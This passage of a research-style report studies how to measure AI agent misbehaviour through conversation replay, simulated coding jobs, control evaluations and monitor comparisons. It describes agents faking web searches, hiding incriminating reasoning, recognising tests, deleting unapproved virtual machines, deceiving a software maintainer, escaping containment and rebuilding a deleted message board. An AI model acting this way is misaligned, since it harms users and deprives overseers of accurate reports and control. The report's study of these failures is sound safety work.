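The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a sharp fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

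Errors like this can come from the test environment or from a change in what users ask. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose that some misbehaviour occurs in 40 of 100,000 real replies, in 10 when they replay the model's own conversations, and in 8 when they replay GPT-5.2's conversations:

| Comparison | What differs | Error |
|---|---|---|
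| Real use (40) and replay of the model's own conversations (10) | Test environment | 4× |
| Replay of its own conversations (10) and of older ones (8) | Mix of conversations | 1.25× |
| Real use (40) and replay of older conversations (8) | Both | 5× |

The two errors multiply when they go in the same direction and partly cancel when they go in opposite directions. If replaying the older conversations had given 20, the forecast would have been off by only a factor of two, even though the test environment would have been no more realistic.

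Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce because web pages and files change.

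The mix of conversations also changes while a single model is in use. Failure rates for the same model varied from week to week, and for the typical kind of misbehaviour this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might work better.

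OpenAI gives the median error of all these forecasts as 1.5×, with the worst errors about ten times larger. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the median errors from using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations as 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for other misbehaviour. These figures measure only the error that comes from the environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

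The same system card reports no calculator hacking in the replay for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier replay missed most of it in GPT-5.4, so this is reassuring only if the improved environment reproduces the behaviour.

Replay did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit found it, which suggests they could have caught it before release. But this evidence covers only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it existed when they ran the test.

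### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Williams and colleagues checked in three ways how readily GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They showed each finished run to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the run came from real use or an evaluation. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people or programs would oversee it.

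| Source of the runs | Recognised as a test when asked | Wrote that it was an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

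Replay unsurprisingly resembles real use, since everything except the last reply is real. The copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to identify the other tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It also misclassified about one in 19 real conversations as tests, typically because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

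A model can fail to mention a test that it could recognise. In eight of the 15 datasets in the scheming tests, the monitor found no run in which GPT-5.2 wrote that its alignment was being tested, yet the separate copy identified nearly every run as an evaluation. The researchers asked the copy directly, so its answers don't prove that the model noticed while it was working, but searching the written reasoning is not enough to rule that out.

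Conventional tests of newer models still had this problem. Apollo Research had concluded that its tests were uninformative about Claude 4.6, and in September 2026 it reached a similar view of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Apollo as saying that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it showed awareness of being evaluated.

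### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because one job can involve hundreds of tool calls, which an unreleased model can't safely make on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' outputs, as in an emulated sandbox.

They replayed about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI's own employees had given Codex, and gave the simulator several aids:

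- a record of what happened in the original job, including any errors from the tools
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them
- access to online services that let it read data but not change anything

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. An indistinguishable simulation would score 50%. The result is impressive, but a different judge might still be able to tell the endings apart. The record of the original job also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a different approach.

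More convincingly, when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's jobs using GPT-5.4 and simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly the same as in the original jobs. The model and the requests were the same in both cases, so the researchers could compare simulated tools with real ones.

OpenAI grades the misbehaviour it finds in these jobs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI put the level 3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. At that rate, even 120,000 replayed jobs per model would contain only about 12 level 3 cases each, too few to reveal a modest difference between the models.

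The monitor could also miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI gave it 21 real level 3 transcripts, ten times each, it rated them correctly 97.6% of the time. But when OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of such cases as level 3. It still rated 95% of them as at least level 2, but human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4.

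Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast severe failures by agents. However, some of the replayed jobs came from employees' use of an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not depend on older jobs alone.

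Some failures in employees' use resembled those in other natural collections. In one case, an employee authorized the agent to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). The agent couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively.

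Results for the next model are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved less, that its misbehaviour was harder to see, or both. This uncertainty matters most for misbehaviour that shows up only in the reasoning, as some of MALT's sandbagging does.

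### Using public conversations instead

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Potts and Sudhof searched for invisible failures. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this approach by replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and comparing the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

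For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, which is surprisingly accurate for conversations that were two to three years old. With recent private data, the average factor was 1.75. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

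Individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but can't show whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

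The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including false claims about completed work and lying about tools. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest. But they also report an average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because six of the eight categories they list are agent-related. The 37-fold figure must use a different measure. They call it "raw", so rates close to zero may have inflated it. It is safer to conclude only that forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate for agent-related failures than for others, by an uncertain amount.

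This is probably because WildChat contains few conversations that resemble an agent's work. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and in 3% the only message was a greeting. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so the results don't show how well WildChat would forecast failures in long coding jobs.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

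### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether it found anything misaligned in each answer, without giving it a list of misbehaviours.

They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing alignment. Unlike their method, Petri generates artificial conversations designed to bring out serious problems, such as deception or attempts to undermine oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 55 pairs of models, the two methods ordered 53 the same way.

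Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods, but don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also determines how a model acts in more serious situations. If so, everyday failures would be a useful warning of worse ones. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary weaknesses, such as making things up or agreeing too readily. Both methods would then measure general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare and serious failures.

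The second explanation seems more plausible, because 10,000 everyday prompts probably give a model very few chances to undermine oversight. Newer models may also do better on both measures, which would make the rankings agree even if the measures otherwise had little in common. A better test would compare WildChat results with only the most serious behaviours in Petri, using models released at about the same time.

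The ranking also warrants some caution because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names in the Petri results from their release dates. Their judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias.

Models can rank in exactly the same order on ordinary and artificial conversations yet fail at very different rates. If three models fail in 1, 2 and 3 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and in 10%, 20% and 30% of artificial ones, the rank correlation is 1, but each model's failure rate is 10,000 times higher in the artificial conversations.

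### When a replay finds no failures

If a replay finds no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. As with repeated attacks, if the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

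p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 100,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per 100,000. The test can't show whether the true rate is much lower.

Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in about one coding session in 1,900. To show at 95% confidence that a new agent has a lower rate, an evaluator would need to sample about 5,700 sessions at random and find no such damage in any of them. To show a rate below one in a million, the evaluator would need three million such sessions.

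The rule also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The runs must also be a random sample of real use. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios all failed when the model's extra safeguards were on, but this doesn't show that an attacker's success rate is at most 2.3% (3/129), because the next attacker won't choose an attack at random from the same set.

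Williams and colleagues use a more cautious upper limit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. They assume their audit detects a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the limit is about 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times what the rule of three would give. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but the limit depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears ten times.

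Replay is of little use for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious failures seem likely and then correcting for the oversampling, much as one could reweight SNARE's results. That would help only if someone could identify the risky conversations. It would not help with a failure that depends on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations may contain no request that would trigger it.

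## Why one kind of evaluation cannot stand in for the other

The cases so far differ in who picked the agent's task and who decided what the agent would do. The table compares them with each other and with a typical control evaluation.

| Case | Who chose the task | Who chose the behaviour | Tools | Labels | Does a base rate follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, 2025 | Organisers | Human attackers | Simulated | Programs and LLM judges, with appeals | No, every session was an attack |
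| Typical control evaluation | Evaluators | Red team | Test environment | Fixed in advance by the red team | No |
| MALT, prompted runs | METR | METR | Test environment | Follow from METR's instructions | No |
| AgentErrata | Benchmark creators | Researchers, at the faulty step | Replayed or edited runs | Follow from the injected fault, with human checks | No |
| SNARE | Researchers | Agent | Coding tools, invented projects | Fixed rules | Only after reweighting with data from real use |
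| Singapore–Korea study | Two institutes | Agent | Imitation servers, some live services | LLM judge, with human checks on a tenth | No |
| MALT, natural runs | METR | Agent | Test environment | Searches, then human review | No |
| OpenAI's chat replay | ChatGPT users | New model | Partly reproduced | LLM judge | Roughly, for single replies |
| Transluce on SWE-chat | Developers who volunteered | Agent | Real | LLM judge, with partial checks | For those developers only |
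| Wink | Meta's engineers | Agent | Real | LLM classifier | For Meta, within the classifier's errors |
| PocketOS deletion | The company | Agent | Real | Accounts by the founder and the cloud provider | No, nobody counted the uneventful jobs |

Estimating a base rate of failure requires cases in which users chose the tasks and the agent chose how to act. The PocketOS incident meets both conditions, but a single incident can't give a rate without a count of the tasks in which such a failure could have occurred.

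Labels are most certain when someone decided in advance what would go wrong. In logs of real work, a judge has to infer what went wrong from the transcript. A developer would therefore save a lot of trouble if one well-controlled test could also show how an agent performs in ordinary use.

### Two different quantities

Let D(x) be the share of deployed jobs that are of type x, and let L(a, x) be the average loss when agent a does such a job with the safeguards on. A reliability evaluation tries to estimate the expected loss of the actual agent over the deployment distribution:

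R = sum over x of D(x) × L(a, x).

A control evaluation replaces the agent's own behaviour with an attack policy π. It looks for the largest expected loss over a set Π of such policies:

W = max over π in Π of [sum over x of D(x) × L(π, x)].

The actual agent a appears only in the first formula. W depends on the tasks, the safeguards and what an attacker with the model's abilities could do. Two equally capable agents behind the same safeguards therefore have the same W, even if one is far more careless.

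In this invented example, an agent cleans up three types of server. The dollar figures are average losses per job, after accounting for cases where the monitor intervenes.

| Type of server | Share of jobs | Agent's own behaviour | Policy 1: destroy data everywhere | Policy 2: steal valuable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | $1 | $40 | $5 |
| Confusing volume names | 9% | $100 | $40 | $5 |
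| Valuable data | 1% | $10 | $200 | $9,000 |
| Average over all jobs | | $10.00 | $41.60 | $94.95 |

R is $10.00, and W is $94.95 if the red team considers only these two policies. About 90% of R comes from servers with confusing names, while about 95% of W comes from servers with valuable data. Renaming the volumes would therefore prevent most of the accidental losses but barely change the worst case. Moving the valuable data elsewhere would prevent most of the worst-case loss but barely reduce the accidental losses.

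### Does a worst-case bound also cover accidents?

An attacker can do anything a careless agent can do, so safeguards that limit the damage from every possible attack must also limit the damage from accidents. With such safeguards, a separate reliability evaluation seems unnecessary.

If Π contains the agent's own behaviour, the maximum loss over Π (W) can't be smaller than the loss from that behaviour (R), so R ≤ W. This holds whatever the agent's intentions are, but only if both evaluations use the same tasks, losses and safeguards, and the red team has found the true maximum.

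The losses often differ because a red team scores only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In the Gray Swan competition, an attempt succeeded only if it caused the violation specified in the scenario. Suppose the evaluators of the tidying agent count only stolen data, and a new filter reduces the worst-case theft to $0.50 per job. That figure could be correct even if the agent still accidentally destroys $10 worth of data per job, because a test for theft doesn't count deleted databases.

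The red team's tasks can also differ from the customer's. If the red team works only on ordinary servers, the worse of its two policies costs $40 per job, but a customer whose servers all have confusing names would lose $100 per job through accidents alone.

Matching the safeguards is hard because they include what the operator does after a failure. As in the earlier example of repeated sabotage, shutting down an agent caught attacking limits the total damage. But an operator who sees an accident will often fix it and keep the agent running, so the losses from accidents keep growing.

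Even with everything matched, the red team may not find the worst policy. If the best policy it finds causes an expected loss of Ŵ, then Ŵ ≤ W. Since R ≤ W as well, either R or Ŵ could be larger. In the example, the red team reports $94.95 but has missed a policy that would cost $135 per job. That policy steals the valuable data, destroys data on ordinary servers, and copies the agent's accident on servers with confusing names. On those servers, the accident does more damage than deliberate destruction because it looks like a normal cleanup and the monitor lets it through. A red team that considers only actions that look like attacks would not think of copying it.

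If the red team had found only a policy that costs $6 per job, that loss would be smaller than the loss from accidents. An evaluator who had measured both would then know that the red team had not found the worst case. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the natural failures, and red teams can use those failures as a source of ideas.

A valid bound can also be too loose to guide a decision. Suppose each job is worth $20 to the operator and the agent's true expected loss is $10 per job. The agent is worth using, but a bound of $94.95 can't show this. The bound also can't help the operator choose between this agent and an equally capable one whose accidents cost ten cents per job. If the bound were $2 and met all the conditions, the operator could stop worrying about both accidents and attacks, but no red-team evidence so far comes close to supporting such a bound for agents with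 broad access.

### A clean record from an agent that waits

The converse argument is that if an agent has done thousands of real jobs without causing harm, it may also be unlikely to attack deliberately.

Suppose an agent would cause harm only when it expected to succeed, and such an opportunity arises in one job in a million. A random sample of 100,000 jobs would have about a 90% chance of including no such opportunity. The sample would then contain no harm, correctly suggesting that harm is rare.

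The problem is that a clean sample limits the frequency of harm rather than its cost. To turn the rule-of-three limit for n clean jobs (3/n) into a limit on expected loss, an evaluator has to multiply it by the largest loss that one failure could cause:

upper limit on expected loss ≈ (3/n) × largest loss per failure.

If an agent completes 100,000 jobs without a failure and an accident can cost at most $1,000, the upper limit on expected loss is three cents per job. If one deliberate act could cost $100 million, the limit is $3,000 per job, and lowering it to three cents would take ten billion jobs without a failure.

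The rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the jobs that evaluators examine as in the others. An agent might misbehave only in jobs where it expects no one to read the log, so even a large sample could miss those jobs.

A clean record is still some evidence. How much depends on how likely a harmful agent would have been to give itself away. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a probability h that the agent has a harmful aim. Let s be the chance that an agent with such an aim would have shown it in the sample, and assume that a harmless agent always produces a clean record. After a clean sample, the probability of a harmful aim is

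h × (1 − s) / [h × (1 − s) + (1 − h)].

If h is 10% and a harmful agent would almost certainly have shown itself (s = 99%), a clean record lowers the probability that the agent is harmful to about 0.1%. If the agent could usually have waited or hidden its actions (s = 20%), the probability falls only to about 8%. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the agent is not a clumsy or impatient attacker, but it does little to rule out a careful one. Red-team tests of the monitor can help estimate s by showing how often the monitor would have noticed harm.

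Ordinary failures might better predict deliberately provoked ones if both had the same cause in the model, but the agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings doesn't show that they do.

### Two monitors and two rankings

The choice of dataset can also determine which safeguard looks better. In a hypothetical example, monitor A catches 95% of attacks and 40% of accidents, while monitor B catches 40% of attacks and 95% of accidents. Both raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs.

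This could happen if A looked for signs of deception and B compared each action with the user's request. An agent that deletes the wrong volume by mistake shows no deception, so A would often miss it. An attack might consist of steps that each seem to fit the request, so B would often miss it.

If a share m of the bad runs in a dataset are attacks, the overall true positive rates are

monitor A: 0.95 × m + 0.40 × (1 − m)

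monitor B: 0.40 × m + 0.95 × (1 − m).

| Attacks as a share of bad runs | Monitor A catches | Monitor B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 89.5% |

The monitors are the same in every row, but a developer who tested them only on the first mix would choose A, and one who tested only on the last would choose B. About 90% of the confirmed bad runs in MALT are prompted, so a single score for all of them would mostly measure how well a monitor detects prompted misbehaviour.

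Real monitors can be this lopsided, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained one on a single kind of misbehaviour.

Reporting the two detection rates separately avoids a misleading average, but it doesn't settle which monitor to use. That also depends on how often accidents and attacks occur and how much they cost. Suppose that 100,000 jobs include 20 accidents at $5,000 each, and that one job in ten million contains an attack that would cost $50 million. If a monitor prevents the whole loss whenever it catches a bad run, the remaining expected losses per 100,000 jobs are:

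| Frequency of attacks | Monitor | Missed accidents | Missed attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million jobs | A | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| One in 10 million jobs | B | $5,000 | $300,000 | $305,000 |
| One in 100 million jobs | A | $60,000 | $2,500 | $62,500 |
| One in 100 million jobs | B | $5,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |

A is the better choice at the higher frequency, even though accidents outnumber attacks by 2,000 to one, and B is better at the lower frequency. They are equally good when one job in 50 million contains an attack. The operator can't learn how often attacks actually occur from any dataset of attacks or accidents. That frequency may also change, since an attacker who learned which monitor the operator uses could switch to the kind of attack it misses.

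Running both monitors would catch 97% of attacks and 97% of accidents if their misses were independent. But it would also flag up to 10% of harmless runs instead of 5%. When attacks and accidents are rare, most flags are already false alarms, so reviewers might not be able to keep up.

### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers compared similar approaches decades before AI agents existed. Some testers look for inputs likely to make a program fail, while others imitate normal use and wait for failures to appear.

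The second approach relies on an operational profile, a list of the things a program does and how often users need each one. It plays the same role as an agent's deployment distribution. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book he co-wrote and says it was meant to make tests, and the reliability measurements from them, as realistic as possible. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives an example adapted from a telephone service at AT&T. Processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases.

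Musa (1993) points out in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that when tests follow usage, a company that has to stop testing early will already have tested the most-used operations the most. But he also adjusted the tests for critical operations, which may be rare but have serious consequences when they fail.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared the two approaches mathematically. They call searching for failures "debug testing" and imitating normal use "operational testing". They asked which approach leaves the program more reliable after engineers have fixed everything the tests found, rather than which finds more failures.

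Their model divides a program's failures into groups, each of which a single fix would remove. Let q_i be the probability that a random input from real use triggers group i, and d_i the probability that a debug test does. A group survives T debug tests with probability (1 − d_i)^T, and if it survives, it still contributes q_i to the program's failure rate. The expected failure rate after testing is therefore

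debug testing: sum over i of q_i × (1 − d_i)^T

operational testing: sum over i of q_i × (1 − q_i)^T.

Debug testing is better if it is more likely than operational testing to find each group of failures. Otherwise, which method is better depends on which groups debug testing finds. Suppose one group affects one input in 1,000, and 50 others each affect one input in ten million. Each debug test has a 1% chance of finding any given small group, but only a 0.01% chance of finding the large one. Before testing, the program fails on 1,005 of every million inputs. After 1,000 debug tests, engineers have fixed nearly all the small groups, but the expected failure rate is still about 905 per million. After 1,000 operational tests, they have probably fixed only the large group, but the expected rate is about 373 per million.

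Testing can keep finding failures without making the program noticeably more reliable, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". In one of their examples, six debug tests found at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But debug testing was slightly less likely to bring the program to its reliability target (4.1% against 5.8%). The debug tester had only one chance to find the most common failure, while the operational tester had six.

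Debug testing can also be the better method. In another example, the tester is good at finding the most common failure and poor at finding 19 rarer ones. After 400 tests, debug testing left an expected failure rate of 2,260 per million inputs, compared with 2,500 for operational testing. After about 1,318 tests, operational testing left the lower rate. The better method can therefore depend on the number of tests. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) later looked for ways to use both in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*.

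Measuring reliability is different from improving it. When failures are extremely rare, operational testing will almost never find one, so Frankl and colleagues see debug testing as the only hope of improving the program further. But debug testing can't show that the program has become reliable enough, because the inputs don't represent real use. Only operational testing could show that, and it would take an infeasible number of tests. Developers of very reliable agents face the same difficulty.

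The comparison with agents has limits. In the model, the same input always gives the same result and each fix removes a group of failures without creating new ones, whereas an agent may handle the same job differently each time and retraining may introduce new failures. Frankl and colleagues also measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, although they note that others could apply their results separately to failures of different severity.

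The largest difference between red-team attacks and naturally occurring failures is that an attacker seeks out rare failures. If a red team finds 50 failures that each affect one input in ten million, fixing them does almost nothing for ordinary users but might remove 50 ways to attack the agent.

### The unauthorized actions of summer 2026

Some failures don't fit neatly into either kind of evaluation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents built on seven models could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

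In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the actions had harmed anyone. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or to attack anything outside the simulated network.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide even to what would happen if AISI repeated the test. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

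They are an even worse guide to ordinary use. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

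One interpretation is that the agents did what they were asked. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and compares the behaviour to reward hacking. On this view, describing the agents as "going rogue" draws attention away from the people who gave them the goal, the tools and the access. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, which fits her interpretation.

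Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents' choices. He points out that they repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorized when those routes seemed useful. He doubts this is a quirk of one company's training, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several companies, even though they have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

Both interpretations have some support. The flawed instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some runs had what they needed to solve the challenge properly and still went beyond it. Deceiving a maintainer was also far outside the assigned task. But AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents understood that the people were real. An agent that believed the maintainer was part of a fictional exercise would have made a serious mistake about its situation, which is different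 from knowingly deceiving a stranger.

Other incidents that summer don't settle the question, because they began in different ways. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that OpenAI's agents escaped containment before breaching the AI platform Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet. OpenAI's agents had also been sharing information through an internal system. Scientific American reported that after the company deleted their message board, they rebuilt it by another method. This looks more like persistence than a single misunderstanding, although the agents may not have known why the board had disappeared.

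The AISI incident is best described as a provoked failure. Nobody chose the harmful behaviour, so by the definitions used for the other cases it was neither prompted misbehaviour nor an attack policy. It wasn't a purely natural failure either, because a hacking task with missing safeguards and sometimes no apparent solution is a strong provocation. The incident can't supply a base rate, but it does show that an agent can produce sustained deception without being asked, which people running control evaluations usually have to assume or request.

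The incident also tested AISI's safeguards by accident. The unauthorized activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring not designed for the evaluation. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The three-day delay is evidence that the monitoring was too slow for this kind of failure. The eventual detection is much weaker evidence about whether the monitoring would catch an agent trying to avoid AISI's attention, since these agents appear to have been trying to solve the challenge.

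To help distinguish the two interpretations, evaluators could repeat the challenge in an isolated copy of the outside world, with a solution that works and an explicit instruction not to involve anyone else. Mitchell's account would look stronger if the agents then stayed within the limits, and Hobbhahn's would if they still crossed them. It would not be surprising if they crossed them, since some ordinary coding agents have broken rules they had just read and discussed.

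METR wants investigators to look at the causes as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If training had rewarded agents for finding unauthorized routes, they could also look for such routes in ordinary work, where nobody was testing for it.
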